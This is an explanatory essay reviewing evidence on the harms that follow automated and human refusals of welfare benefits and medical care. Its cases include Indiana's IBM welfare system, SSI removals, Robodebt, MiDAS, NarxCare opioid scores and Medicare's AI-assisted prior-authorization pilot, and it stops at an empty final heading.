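Governments know who has stopped receiving benefits, and researchers can link those people to tax, credit and court records. The evidence about harm after a refusal is therefore better for welfare than for websites. But each of the two best studies covers only part of the question. One measured how many people lost benefits when Indiana automated its welfare offices, and the other measured what young Americans did after human reviewers ended their disability payments.

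### Missing paperwork and mismatched data

Automation removes people from benefits in two main ways. The first is missed paperwork. Claimants have to renew every few months by returning a form, sending documents and perhaps answering a phone call, and software closes the case if anything is missing by the deadline, without anyone having to conclude that the claimant is ineligible. The second is data matching, in which software compares a claim with other records, such as tax returns or payroll data, and treats a difference as a sign of error or fraud. Ray lost his rent assistance this way when a program confused him with a well-paid man of the same name.

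Failing to finish the paperwork is weak evidence that someone doesn't need help. Homonoff and Somerville (2021), in *Program Recertification Costs*, studied renewals of food aid under the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP). Households given an interview date later in the month had less time to rebook if they missed it. They were 22% less likely to renew, although the date has no bearing on eligibility. Most of those who failed to renew for this reason soon re-enrolled, but a quarter stayed off the programme for more than a year. Homonoff and Somerville estimated the average loss at $600 in benefits over the following year.

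A different problem with data matching is that honest claimants far outnumber dishonest ones, so most of the people it flags can be honest. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 claimants are cheating, and the software flags 90% of the cheats and only 5% of everyone else. It will flag 900 cheats and 4,950 honest people, so about 85% of the people it flags have done nothing wrong. These errors do little damage if staff investigate each match before acting, but a great deal if the office treats a match as proof.

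### How Indiana automated its welfare offices

Indiana's welfare caseworkers used to have their own list of families, whom they met in person and helped with the forms. In December 2006 the state gave IBM a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract to process applications and renewals remotely, hoping to reduce fraud and costs and make applying more convenient. About 1,500 of the agency's 2,200 employees moved to IBM's call centres, where they took tasks from a computerised queue, so claimants spoke to somebody different every time they rang. The state still made the final decisions on eligibility. This system was much simpler than modern AI, but it replaced caseworkers who knew each case, as AI systems often do.

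*Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (Wu and Meyer, 2023) describes what went wrong. Claimants had to resubmit documents so that IBM could scan them, and by early 2009 nearly 283,000 documents had gone missing. Staff often treated a mistake on a form as a refusal to cooperate, and sent notices that didn't explain the mistake. Some staff recommended refusing claims prematurely because this made their work look punctual. People could reapply or appeal, but either could take months. When the state later sued IBM, its complaint described a woman who lost her benefits after missing a renewal interview, even though she had rung the call centre to tell them she was in hospital with terminal cancer.

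The system reached 12 counties in October 2007, 27 more in March 2008 and another 20 that May. Indiana halted the rollout in January 2009, with 59 of its 92 counties converted, and ended the contract in December. The 33 counties that never got the system gave Wu and Meyer a comparison group, although they left out the two most populous because these were so unlike the rest. They used records on nearly 3 million recipients, linked to tax data, to compare how enrolment changed in each group. Before the rollout, enrolment had followed similar trends in both. Afterwards it fell in the converted counties relative to the others:

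| | Food aid (SNAP) | Cash aid for families (TANF) | Medicaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one year | −15% | −24% | −4% |
| Average over three years | −10% | −19% | −3% |
| Four years after the system ended | −3%, too uncertain to distinguish from zero | No difference | −2% |
| Usual time between renewals | 6 to 12 months | 6 months | 12 months |

TANF is Temporary Assistance for Needy Families, and Medicaid is public health insurance for people with low incomes. The Medicaid results are the least certain. The three-year Medicaid estimate was no longer statistically significant once Wu and Meyer accounted for IBM converting whole groups of neighbouring counties at once.

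These estimates are more informative than the figures journalists reported. According to The Nation, more than a million residents had lost or failed to get benefits by 2009, and refusals were 54% higher than in the previous three years. But a severe recession had begun in the meantime. More people apply for help in a recession, so refusals would have risen under any system. Comparing counties largely avoids this problem, because unemployment followed similar trends in the converted counties and the others.

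Enrolment in cash aid (TANF) fell furthest, apparently because families had to renew it most often. Another possible explanation was that TANF recipients are poorer and find bureaucracy harder to cope with. Wu and Meyer tested this by following people who had received all three benefits before the rollout. Among them, enrolment fell by 11.5% in TANF and 4.2% in SNAP, and hardly changed in Medicaid. Since the same people kept one benefit and lost another, the difference must come mostly from the programmes' renewal procedures.

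### Who lost benefits at entry and at renewal

Among new applicants, the system mainly kept out the less needy. New food aid recipients in the converted counties had past incomes 8.9% lower, and disability rates 6.7% higher, than those elsewhere. Some economists see this as an advantage of a tedious application process, because people who barely need help won't bother to finish it.

At renewal, the opposite happened. People who dropped out of food aid in the converted counties had past incomes 7.9% lower and disability rates 5.1% higher than people who dropped out elsewhere. Wu and Meyer suggest that bureaucracy drives away both the people who need help least and the people who need it most. People with little need are more common among new applicants, while the neediest stay on benefits longer and so are more common among people who have to renew. The people still enrolled were slightly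 needier on average than before, so if the researchers had looked only at them, they might have concluded that the system had directed aid to the right people.

IBM's system may also have prevented some mistaken payments. The share of Indiana's food aid cases that received too much fell sharply after 2008 compared with the national figure, so some of the people who lost benefits were probably ineligible. But Wu and Meyer conclude that the system caused many more wrongful refusals, mostly of needier people.

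It isn't clear why the Medicaid losses lasted. TANF enrollment recovered because most adults can receive TANF only for a limited time, so few of the people the system affected would still have been enrolled years later anyway. People stay on Medicaid much longer. In Indiana, 76% of new Medicaid recipients were still enrolled a year later, compared with 30% for TANF. Most of the Medicaid decline came from people who never joined rather than people who dropped out. Someone who gave up on an application in 2008 might otherwise have had insurance for years, which could explain part of the lasting gap. Others may have decided that applying again was pointless. Wu and Meyer leave the cause to future research, along with what happened to the people who lost benefits.

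### Losing disability benefits at 18

In *Does Welfare Prevent Crime?*, Deshpande and Mueller-Smith studied what happens after people lose a benefit. Supplemental Security Income (SSI) gives cash to low-income people with disabilities, including children. Children qualify if a disability limits them in activities normal for their age, but adults must be unable to work. A welfare reform law that took effect on 22 August 1996 required a medical review for SSI recipients who turned 18 after that date. Previously, almost all children on SSI moved to the adult programme at 18 without a review.

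A teenager who turned 18 on 21 August therefore almost certainly kept the benefit, while one who turned 18 two days later probably faced a review. Comparing these teenagers is a natural experiment, like comparing patients who score 69 and 70 at Marta's clinic, except that nobody could adjust a birthday to help a particular person.

Turning 18 just after the cut-off raised the chance of removal by 36 percentage points. It also raised the number of criminal charges over the next two decades from 2.04 to 2.21 per person. Dividing the 0.17 extra charges by 0.36 gives just under half an extra charge for each person removed. Deshpande and Mueller-Smith scaled up their other results in the same way:

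| Outcome from age 18 to 38 | Without removal | With removal |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal charges per person | 2.04 | 2.50 |
| Charges for offences that bring in money | 0.63 | 1.0 |
| All other charges | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Share with any charge for an offence that brings in money | 24% | 33% |
| Chance of being in prison during a given year | 4.7% | 7.6% |
| Chance of earning over $15,000 in a given year | 11% | 16% |

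The roughly 20% rise in all charges is not statistically significant at the 5% level. The 60% rise in charges for offences that bring in money, such as theft, burglary, fraud, drug dealing and prostitution, is much more certain, and suggests that people were replacing the income they had lost. Women's charges for these offences nearly tripled, and their chance of being in prison in a given year rose from 0.7% to more than 2%.

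Removal increased the share of young people charged with a money-making offence by about 9 percentage points. Some found work instead, as supporters of the reform had hoped, but removal increased the share with steady earnings by only about 4 points. Few people did both, and over time they tended to settle into either legal work or crime.

The effects also lasted longer than the difference in benefits. Many people on the safe side of the cut-off later left SSI for other reasons, and some who had lost it got it back. In the first five years, removal made people 45 percentage points less likely to be receiving SSI, but by 2007 to 2012 the gap was only 14 points. Over the same period, the effect on money-making offences grew from 3.6 to 5.7 percentage points. A criminal record makes it harder to get a job, and some people lost their jobs in the recession. A welfare office that followed these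 teenagers for only a year or two would have missed most of the harm.

Each removal saved taxpayers about $49,000 over two decades, made up of $37,700 in SSI, $8,400 in Medicaid and $3,000 in extra tax. But it cost them about $41,000, including $30,200 for prison and other corrections and $10,800 for police and courts. That cancels 83% of the saving, before counting an estimated $85,600 in harm to victims of crime. Most of the saving was also money that the young people lost, so the result was worse for society as a whole than for public finances.

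Human examiners made these removals without an algorithm. In many cases they may have been right that the person could work and so was no longer entitled to SSI. The extra crime therefore can't be blamed only on mistaken decisions, and a perfectly accurate automated review could have similar effects.

### Does automating welfare increase debt and crime?

Automation can remove people from benefits, and removal can lead to crime, but it would be wrong to multiply the two studies' results together. The 18-year-olds lost nearly $10,000 a year, at an age when a first job or conviction can shape the rest of their lives. A household that misses a renewal interview usually loses much less and is often back on the programme within months. A retired couple who lose their food aid are also less likely than a teenager to start stealing, and may instead skip meals, which would not appear in court records.

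Deshpande and Mueller-Smith discuss how far their results apply to other people. The teenagers who lost SSI tended to have the mildest conditions, so they resemble other low-income young people more than the average SSI recipient does. But growing up with the benefit may have affected how they responded to losing it.

In *Welfare Programs, Eligibility Tightening, and Financial Distress*, Tabak and Bhardwaj compared Indiana counties before and after they switched to IBM's automated welfare system, using credit records from a 1% sample of American consumers and crime figures that police report to the FBI. Bankruptcies, debts in collection and crime, mainly property crime, rose in the counties that switched. A 2023 version, Bhardwaj and Tabak's *Effect of Redetermination of Safety-net on Financial Distress and Local Crime*, also found that credit scores fell.

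This is the most direct evidence that automating welfare can cause harm elsewhere, and the rise in property crime fits what happened to the 18-year-olds. But the paper is unpublished, and it compares places rather than claimants, so we can't tell whether the people who lost benefits were the ones who went bankrupt or stole. The converted counties were also poorer and more rural, so the recession may have affected them differently in ways that unemployment figures miss.

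Similarly, a working paper described in *We Need to See the Bigger Picture* (Burness, 2024) found that crime rose after Tennessee removed some 200,000 people from Medicaid. Tennessee cut the programme rather than automating it, so this study also tests the effects of losing benefits.

### False debts in Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands

Data matching can also lead the government to bill people for benefits it paid them years ago. They then have to find the money quickly, even if they now have a job and no longer claim benefits.

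In 2013 Michigan adopted a $47 million system called MiDAS to detect fraud in unemployment insurance. Gilman (2020), in *How algorithms intended to root out welfare fraud often punish the poor*, reports that it made roughly 48,000 accusations, five times as many as the previous system. It looked for conflicts between a claimant's information and other records, but couldn't tell fraud from an innocent mistake. The state demanded the money back with interest, plus a penalty of four times the amount. Someone accused of wrongly claiming $2,000 would owe $10,000 before interest. To collect, the state took money from wages, bank accounts and tax refunds. Gilman, a law professor who represents benefit claimants, lists evictions, bankruptcies, homelessness and suicides among the results.

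When Michigan reviewed about 22,000 accusations that the software had made on its own, it found that 93% were wrong. A later review of cases in which staff had played some part found that 44% were wrong. Human involvement probably helped, although the two sets of cases may have differed in other ways. An error rate of 44% is still terrible for accusations of fraud.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, calculated welfare debts by wrongly treating average income as actual income. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's records often showed only a total for the year, which the scheme divided evenly across 26 fortnights. For example, a student might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and correctly report no income while claiming benefits for the other half. Averaging would make it look as if she had earned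 A$500 in every fortnight, including those in which she reported nothing. The government would then ask her to disprove a debt she never owed, perhaps with payslips from an employer that had since closed.

The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and had collected A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. The government took some of this money directly, including the tax refund of Deanna Amato, whose court case helped to end the scheme. Many others paid because they believed the debt letter or saw no way to fight it. The commission also heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

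In the Netherlands, the tax authority accused tens of thousands of parents of misusing childcare benefits. From 2013 a risk model helped choose which applications staff would check, and in 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the model had unlawfully used whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen. The model only selected cases. Families fell into debt because the rules were harsh and officials and courts applied them strictly. Even a small error, such as failing to pay a minor part of the childcare bill, could mean repaying a whole year's benefit, and some families owed tens of thousands of euros. A parliamentary committee described this in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice", 2020), and the government resigned a month later.

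Parents labelled as fraudsters also lost the safest way to deal with the debt. The tax authority normally let people repay in affordable instalments, but it refused this to parents it judged to have acted deliberately or with gross negligence. A family that had already lost the benefit, and could have managed €100 a month, might have to borrow elsewhere, fall behind on the rent or lose part of its wages.

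These inquiries documented severe harm to particular people, but they weren't designed to estimate how many bankruptcies or evictions the systems caused. Some people who received a false debt would have gone bankrupt anyway. In the Dutch case, authorities had taken more than a thousand children of affected parents into care, and many people blamed the scandal. In 2022 Statistics Netherlands compared affected families with similar ones and found no sign that the scandal had increased child protection measures on average. Some parents may still have lost their children because of the debt, but the total number of children taken into care doesn't measure the harm the scandal caused.

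### Arkansas's online work reports

In June 2018 Arkansas began requiring some adults on Medicaid to spend 80 hours a month working, volunteering or studying, and to report their hours on a website. At first the rule covered people aged 30 to 49. The state used its own data to exempt most of them automatically, but the rest had to report every month, and anyone who failed to do so for three months lost coverage until the next year. The website closed from 9 p.m. to 7 a.m., and people could not report by phone until December. About 18,000 people had lost coverage by the end of the year. A federal judge stopped the policy in March 2019.

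Benjamin Sommers and colleagues (2019), in *Medicaid Work Requirements — Results from the First Year in Arkansas*, surveyed low-income adults in Arkansas and three other southern states. Among Arkansans aged 30 to 49, the share without insurance rose from 10.5% in 2016 to 14.5% in 2018. Employment didn't rise significantly, and it had little room to, because more than 95% of the people targeted by the work requirement already met it or should have been exempt. A third of them had never heard of it. The policy therefore mostly tested whether people knew they had to report and could use the website.

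In a follow-up survey, Sommers and colleagues (2020) questioned people in the same age group who had lost coverage in the past year. Because of the cost, 56% had since delayed medical care and 64% had delayed taking medicine, while half had serious trouble paying medical debts. These problems were less common among people who had kept their coverage. Losing insurance doesn't explain the whole difference, since people who lose it may have been in more difficulty to begin with, but someone who suddenly has to pay for care would be expected to delay it. Coverage recovered after the judge's ruling, unlike Medicaid enrolment in Indiana's converted counties.

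### When automation keeps people enrolled

The same data matching that removes some people from benefits can spare others the paperwork. If payroll records show that a family's income is still below the limit, software can renew its insurance without sending a form, so the family has no deadline to miss. State Medicaid offices have to try this before they ask for documents. Pandemic rules had stopped states from removing people from Medicaid, and when the rules ended in 2023, states had to review everyone enrolled. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that about six in ten of the people who kept their coverage did so through automatic renewal.

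Automatic enrolment can also help many more eligible people get benefits. Mark Shepard and Myles Wagner studied a health insurance programme in Massachusetts that stopped enrolling eligible people automatically and asked them to take one extra step. Enrolment fell by 33%, and the people who dropped out were more often young, healthy and poor. Processing each case by hand is therefore not always kinder to claimants. Online applications also help people who can't take a day off work to visit an office, which was one of Indiana's original aims.

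A mistake in automatic renewal can still remove hundreds of thousands of people from Medicaid. In 2023 federal officials discovered that software in about 30 states was checking the eligibility of whole households instead of individuals. Children can qualify for Medicaid at higher family incomes than their parents can. But if a parent no longer qualified, the software also didn't renew the children automatically, and they lost coverage if nobody returned a renewal form. About 500,000 people, many of them children, got their coverage back afterward.

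If the software renews everyone whose records confirm that they are eligible and sends the rest to a caseworker, missing data creates some extra work for the office. But if the software closes a case whenever it can't find a match, claimants lose their insurance because of missing data. After ending IBM's contract, Indiana continued to modernise its system but moved eligibility decisions back to local offices, where claimants could more easily meet a caseworker.

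### The national Medicaid work requirement

A 2025 federal law will apply a rule much like Arkansas's across most of the country. Paluzzi (2026), in *Medicaid Work Requirements Start No Later Than January 1, 2027*, explains that the rule covers some adults aged 19 to 64. They must show 80 hours a month of work, community service or a work programme, or attend school at least half-time. Exempt groups include pregnant women, parents of children aged 13 or younger, and medically frail people.

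People can also qualify by earning 80 times the federal minimum wage, which is $580 a month. Software can check this fairly easily, because payroll records show earnings even when they don't show hours. Someone who earns $15 an hour qualifies with about 39 hours of work a month. The law requires states to use such data where they can before they ask people for proof. Automated checks could therefore clear many workers without paperwork, whereas Arkansas's system of monthly reports failed to clear thousands of people.

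The checks will work less well for people paid in cash, and payroll records can't show that someone is too ill to work. Federal rules let states take a person's word for it during the first year, but Associated Press' *Trump's new Medicaid rules will kick in, and GOP states are tougher* (2026) reports that at least six states will demand documents immediately. Someone too frail to work might then be unable to afford the doctor's appointment that would prove it.

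*Medicaid work requirements set to take effect in over 40 states* (St. George, August 2026) reported that 6 million people could lose coverage. *Trump administration delays enforcement of Medicaid work requirements for six months* (Landi, 2026) reports that states may now test and improve their systems until 30 June 2027 without removing anyone for failing to comply. The delay is optional, and at the end of November millions of people still didn't know when the rules would apply to them (Associated Press, *Medicaid work requirements leave millions uncertain as states prepare for 2027 changes*, 2026).

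If some states start removing people in January and others wait until July, researchers could repeat the Indiana comparison across much of the country, this time with hospital, credit and court records as well as enrolment figures.

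## Automated decisions about medical care

Doctors and pharmacists across the United States can see a score much like Marta's when they look up a patient's opioid prescriptions. Researchers have followed many thousands of patients whose opioids were stopped or reduced, but can't tell how often a score was the reason. In WISeR, a 2026 Medicare pilot, private companies use AI to help review treatment requests. Researchers have measured how much treatment fell under the pilot, but not what the patients did instead.

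### How NarxCare scores patients

American states keep databases of prescriptions for opioids, sedatives, stimulants and other controlled drugs. NarxCare, a program sold by the company Bamboo Health, uses these records to give each patient separate scores for opioids, sedatives and stimulants, and an Overdose Risk Score from 0 to 999 for the risk of an accidental fatal overdose. *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms* (McElfresh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reported that 44 of the country's 54 prescription monitoring programmes used it. Some clinics' software displays the scores next to a patient's height, weight and allergies, according to *Paths Forward for Clinicians Amidst the Rise of Unregulated Clinical Decision Support* (Buonora, Axson and colleagues, 2023). Pharmacists at Walmart also see the scores.

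Bamboo Health keeps the formula secret, so outsiders disagree about what goes into it. The New York Times' *Say Hello to Your Addiction Risk Score* (2024) lists the number of doctors, pharmacies and prescriptions as apparent inputs. Pozzi (2023), in *Automated opioid risk scores*, adds how far patients travel, how they pay, and whether they have a criminal record or a history of sexual abuse. The company's promotional material mentions only data from the state databases. These accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because some states include criminal records in those databases.

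Bamboo Health gives doctors contradictory instructions for using the scores. It tells them not to refuse a drug solely because of a score, and its marketing describes the scores as a way of "raising awareness", but its user guides recommend particular actions for particular ranges of scores. Doctors also have to consider their own licences. A doctor who prescribes to a high-scoring patient may have to defend the decision if anything goes wrong, but will probably never hear about a refusal. This can lead doctors to refuse drugs to patients above a certain score even where no rule sets a threshold.

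The New York Times describes a woman with endometriosis, a painful gynaecological disease, whose hospital stopped her opioids. Her gynaecologist then dropped her because of a high score. She had no drug problem. Prescriptions for her two dogs seem to have been entered in the database under her name, as if she were collecting drugs from several prescribers. Pharmacies repeatedly turned away another high-scoring patient seeking an addiction treatment that lowers the risk of overdose. These cases show that a score can lead to a harmful refusal, but not how often it does.

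### How accurate are the scores?

The published tests of the Overdose Risk Score cover a small group of patients in Ohio, Indiana and Michigan. McElfresh and colleagues report that the score predicted opioid problems to some extent, about as well as simpler checks for warning signs. Nobody had tested whether patients do better when their doctors see the score.

One study compared NarxCare with a World Health Organization questionnaire about drug use. Buonora and colleagues give NarxCare's false positive rate as 17% and its false negative rate as 13%. If those rates held for 1,000 patients of whom 30 were addicted to opioids, the score would flag 26 of the 30, along with about 165 people who weren't addicted. More than 3% of long-term opioid patients are addicted, so a larger share of the flags would be correct in a pain clinic. Some of the "false" positives may also be people who misuse drugs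 and didn't admit it on the questionnaire.

People in severe pain were more likely than others to get a score that was too high, as were people who were widowed, retired, disabled or on leave from work. A separate study found that about 20% of patients who met a common definition of "doctor shopping" had cancer. They saw several prescribers because their treatment required it. Buonora and colleagues argue that guidance from the U.S. Food and Drug Administration implies that NarxCare should go through the approval process for medical devices. As far as they knew in 2023, it hadn't.

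### Predicting risk and predicting the effect of a refusal

Even a perfectly accurate risk score isn't enough to decide who should be refused a prescription. Angela Kilby, an economist who has studied these programs, points out in The New York Times that NarxCare predicts a patient's risk of addiction, not whether a new prescription would change that risk. A person who is already addicted will get a high score, but refusing the prescription won't end the addiction and may lead the person to use street drugs.

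Take two invented groups of 100 patients. One consists of people like Marta, who have taken opioids for years. If the clinic prescribes, 20 of them will overdose within a year, and if it refuses, 26 will. The other group has never taken opioids. Four of them will overdose if the clinic prescribes and one if it refuses. The clinic has four possible policies:

| Policy | Overdoses, long-term patients | Overdoses, new patients | Total |
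|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse only long-term patients | 26 | 4 | 30 |
| Refuse everyone | 26 | 1 | 27 |
| Prescribe to everyone | 20 | 4 | 24 |
| Refuse only new patients | 20 | 1 | 21 |

An accurate score would rank the long-term patients as the riskier group, so a clinic that refuses high scorers would refuse only them. This is the worst of the four policies, because refusal causes six more overdoses among the long-term patients and prevents three among the new ones. The clinic needs to know this net effect of refusing, and it would also have to count untreated pain, which the table leaves out.

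A risk score is a better guide to whom to refuse when refusal helps the riskiest patients most, which is plausible for people who aren't yet dependent. In the earlier calculation for Marta's clinic, refusing the top scorers always helped, but only because the calculation assumed they were no more likely than anyone else to go to a dealer. If dependence raises both the score and the chance of going to a dealer, that assumption is wrong for the patients the clinic refuses.

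To estimate the effect of a refusal, researchers have to find similar patients whom doctors treated differently. Training a more accurate model on the same records isn't enough.

### What happens when doctors withdraw opioids

Several studies have compared patients whose opioid prescriptions were stopped with patients who kept theirs. All of them share a weakness, which is that doctors often stop prescribing because they see signs of trouble, and patients in trouble are more likely to overdose whatever the doctor does.

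Coffin, Rowe and colleagues (2020), in *Illicit opioid use following changes in opioids prescribed for chronic non-cancer pain*, interviewed about 600 patients of San Francisco's public clinics. Interviewers helped patients remember when they had used heroin or non-prescribed painkillers by drawing a timeline of each patient's life since 2012, with events such as weddings and house moves. Staff who hadn't seen the answers took the prescription history from medical records. After a patient's prescription ended, the odds of using heroin more often were 1.57 times as high as for patients whose dose hadn't changed, and the odds of using non-prescribed painkillers more often were 1.75 times as high.

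These results are mostly about people with a history of drug use. Half of the patients had used illicit opioids before the analysis began, and only 38 of the 181 who reported using them later had not used them before. The study also missed the worst outcomes, since nobody could interview patients who had died.

Patients whose doses went up also had 1.67 times the odds of using heroin afterwards. Perhaps worsening pain led to both the higher dose and the heroin use. Something similar could explain part of the apparent effect of stopping, although the researchers adjusted for earlier drug use and other signs of trouble.

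A Canadian study looked at overdoses directly. Kennedy, Crabtree and colleagues (2022), in *Discontinuation and tapering of prescribed opioids and risk of overdose*, followed 14,037 people in British Columbia who had taken opioids for pain for at least 90 days. The researchers gave some patients more weight than others in the analysis, so that those who stopped would resemble those who continued in dose, illnesses and other recorded characteristics. The table shows overdose rates relative to patients who continued:

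| Patients | After stopping | During a gradual reduction |
|---|---|---|
| No diagnosed opioid addiction | 1.44 | No clear difference |
| Diagnosed, not taking addiction medicine | 3.18 | 0.31 |
| Diagnosed, taking addiction medicine | 2.52 | No clear difference |

Weighting can't correct for things nobody recorded, such as a doctor's suspicion that a patient was selling pills. The study also counted any gap of seven days or more as stopping, so it mixes patients whose doctors refused them with patients who chose to stop. The low figure of 0.31 comes from a small group, but it suggests that how a prescription ends matters a great deal.

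An American study found that even reducing a patient's opioid dose can be dangerous. *Association of Dose Tapering With Overdose or Mental Health Crisis Among Patients Prescribed Long-term Opioids* (Alicia Agnoli and colleagues, 2021) used insurance records for 113,618 people who had taken a stable, fairly high dose for a year. Patients whose dose was cut by at least 15% had 9.3 hospital or emergency visits for overdose or withdrawal per 100 people per year, compared with 5.5 among patients without a cut. For mental health crises, the rates were 7.6 and 3.3. Faster reductions carried more risk.

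The Canadian and American results on dose reductions are hard to compare. The American patients took higher doses, and a single cut of 15% was enough to count as a reduction, whereas the Canadian definition required at least two smaller cuts. American doctors may also have cut doses for patients who were already struggling, which neither study can rule out.

The danger of stopping opioids seems to depend on how long a patient has taken them, as Kilby's argument would suggest. Elizabeth Oliva and colleagues (2020) studied almost 1.4 million American veterans in *Associations between stopping prescriptions for opioids, length of opioid treatment, and overdose or suicide deaths in US veterans*. Among people treated for 30 days or less, those who stopped died of overdose or suicide at 1.67 times the rate of those who continued. Among people treated for more than 400 days, as Marta had been after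 six years on oxycodone, those who stopped died at 6.77 times the rate of those who continued.

These studies don't measure a harm ratio, but Coffin and colleagues cite estimates that suggest a rough one. Injecting heroin carries about three times the overdose risk of injecting prescription painkillers, and fentanyl carries about four times the risk of heroin, so the ratio for fentanyl is about 12. At that ratio, refusals would cause more overdoses than they prevented if more than one in twelve refused people switched to fentanyl and the rest gave up without harm. The ratio would probably be higher for Marta, because swallowing tablets as prescribed is safer than injecting them.

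### The new OxyContin pill

In August 2010 the maker of OxyContin, a brand of oxycodone, replaced it with a version that is hard to crush or dissolve, to make it harder to snort or inject. Patients who swallowed their tablets could carry on as before. The change shows what happens when a company blocks one way of using a drug for everybody at once, though no software was involved. Doctors didn't choose who was affected, so the comparison avoids the main weakness of the patient studies.

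The new pill did reduce misuse of OxyContin. Theodore Cicero and Matthew Ellis (2015), in *Abuse-Deterrent Formulations and the Prescription Opioid Abuse Epidemic in the United States*, surveyed people entering treatment for opioid addiction. The share who had misused OxyContin in the past month fell from 45% in early 2009 to 26% in late 2012, then stopped falling. Some people had learned to defeat the new coating, and others had moved to different opioids, particularly heroin.

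Abby Alpert, David Powell and Rosalie Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, found that after OxyContin was reformulated, heroin deaths rose much faster in the states where OxyContin misuse had been highest. William Evans, Ethan Lieber and Patrick Power (2019), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, found that heroin deaths began to climb the month after the new pill arrived. They estimated that each prescription opioid death the new pill prevented was replaced by about one heroin death.

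Heroin was also becoming easier to get in some places, which could explain part of the rise if those places had more OxyContin misuse. The new pill may also have had a slower benefit, by stopping some people from ever starting to inject. But a later paper by Powell and Pacula, *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses* (2021), found that total overdose deaths eventually rose more in states with more early misuse, as fentanyl spread through the illegal market that had grown since 2010. A company that judged the new pill by sales or misuse of OxyContin would have considered it a success.

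### Veterans' hospitals review patients instead

The US Veterans Health Administration also scores opioid patients, using a program called STORM that estimates their risk of an overdose or a suicide-related event. In this program, a high score leads to a case review, in which staff from several specialities look at the patient's treatment. STORM shows them the reasons for the score, the patient's other doctors, and suggestions based on clinical guidelines. The staff might prescribe naloxone, which reverses an overdose, or arrange addiction treatment.

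Kiersten Strombotne and colleagues (2023) reported a randomised test of these reviews in *Effect of a Predictive Analytics-Targeted Program in Patients on Opioids*. Hospitals had to review their riskiest patients, and the researchers randomly varied when each of 140 medical centres had to extend the requirement to more patients. Among the 44,042 high-risk patients analysed, those who came under the requirement had about five times the odds of getting a review and 22% lower odds of dying from any cause within four months.

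This is much better evidence than anyone has for NarxCare, but the result is puzzling because the reviews were associated with fewer deaths yet had no detectable effect on overdoses, suicide attempts or the other serious events the researchers tracked. A team that looks closely at a patient's records may notice a dangerous drug combination or an untreated illness, which could prevent other kinds of deaths. The result could also be due to chance, since the researchers tested many outcomes, although the range of plausible effects on deaths (a reduction of 6% to 35%) excludes zero.

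The trial also didn't compare reviews with refusals. The control patients had STORM scores too, and their doctors could review them voluntarily, so the trial tested the effect of requiring a review. A review can still end in a reduced dose. McElfresh and colleagues add that STORM predicts less accurately for veterans who are older, female or not white, and that its developers had updated it only once, with data from 2014 and 2015. Inaccurate scores can still do harm, mainly when they miss a patient at risk, since wrongly flagging a patient mostly takes up staff time.

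### AI-assisted approval in Medicare

Medicare insures Americans who are 65 or older or have certain disabilities. Private Medicare plans often require *prior authorisation*, meaning a doctor needs the insurer's approval before a treatment. Traditional Medicare, which the government runs, rarely did until 1 January 2026, when the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) started the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, or WISeR, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot could affect about 6.4 million people and is due to run until the end of 2031.

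Medicare's prior authorization program covers 13 services, including spinal steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators, skin substitutes for slow-healing wounds and some knee and neck operations. A doctor sends the request and medical records to the private company assigned to the state, which uses AI to help check them against Medicare's rules. The company can approve or refuse a request, but a human clinician must review every refusal. Axios' *Medicare's prior authorization has doctors on edge* (2025) explains that doctors may skip the request, but they then face a review after the treatment and may not get paid.

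The companies earn a share of the money that Medicare saves. EFF, the digital rights group that sued for the pilot's records, puts that share at up to 20%, according to Courthouse News. At 20%, a company that refuses a $1,000 procedure earns $200 if the refusal stands, and nothing if it approves. CMS pays companies less if they score badly on speed and accuracy, but EFF says the reduction is only 5% to 10%, which would leave at least $180 of the $200.

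CMS also withholds the payment if the patient wins on appeal. This gives the companies a reason not to refuse patients who are likely to appeal and win, but it does little for those who never appeal. *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare's New AI Review* (Terzo, 2026) links to figures for private Medicare plans in 2024, when patients appealed one in ten refusals and won four in five of those appeals.

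CMS has a serious case for checking these services. According to Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*, the agency cited an estimate that about a quarter of American health spending is wasted. Medicare's annual bill for skin substitutes rose from roughly $250 million in 2019 to more than $10 billion in 2024, far faster than the number of people with wounds. *A Controlled Trial of Arthroscopic Surgery for Osteoarthritis of the Knee*, by Bruce Moseley and colleagues (2002), found that patients who had a common knee operation did no better than patients who had a fake one. A refusal can spare such a patient the risks of an operation that would not help. In *Medicare Program Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025), CMS also pointed out that private Medicare plans already used AI in this way, with a health professional reviewing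 refusals.

### How much treatment fell

Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett published the first study of the pilot's effects in the medical journal *JAMA* in October 2026. As University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* describes, they used electronic health records to compare traditional Medicare patients in the six states with those in the rest of the country, from two years before the launch to six months after it. Use of the targeted services fell relative to the other states:

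| | January to March | April to June | All six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steroid injections into the spine | −21% | −9% | −15% |
| Other targeted services | −21% | −18% | About −20% |

Some services had been on the original list for the pilot, but CMS never applied the rule to them. Their use didn't change significantly, which makes it unlikely that something else in these states caused the drop.

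*Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) gives the raw figures from the letter, which show that injections fell by 7% in the pilot states but rose by 14% elsewhere. More than half of the program's effect was therefore to prevent an increase in injections, which figures from the pilot states alone would not show.

The effect on injections faded quickly. In Brown University's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026), Barnett suggests that doctors were adapting to the new system, perhaps by learning what the reviewers want to see. Another likely reason is that patients who were waiting for approval in February got their injections in April. In that case, the first quarter's figure includes many delayed treatments as well as ones that never happened.

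### What the government's records show

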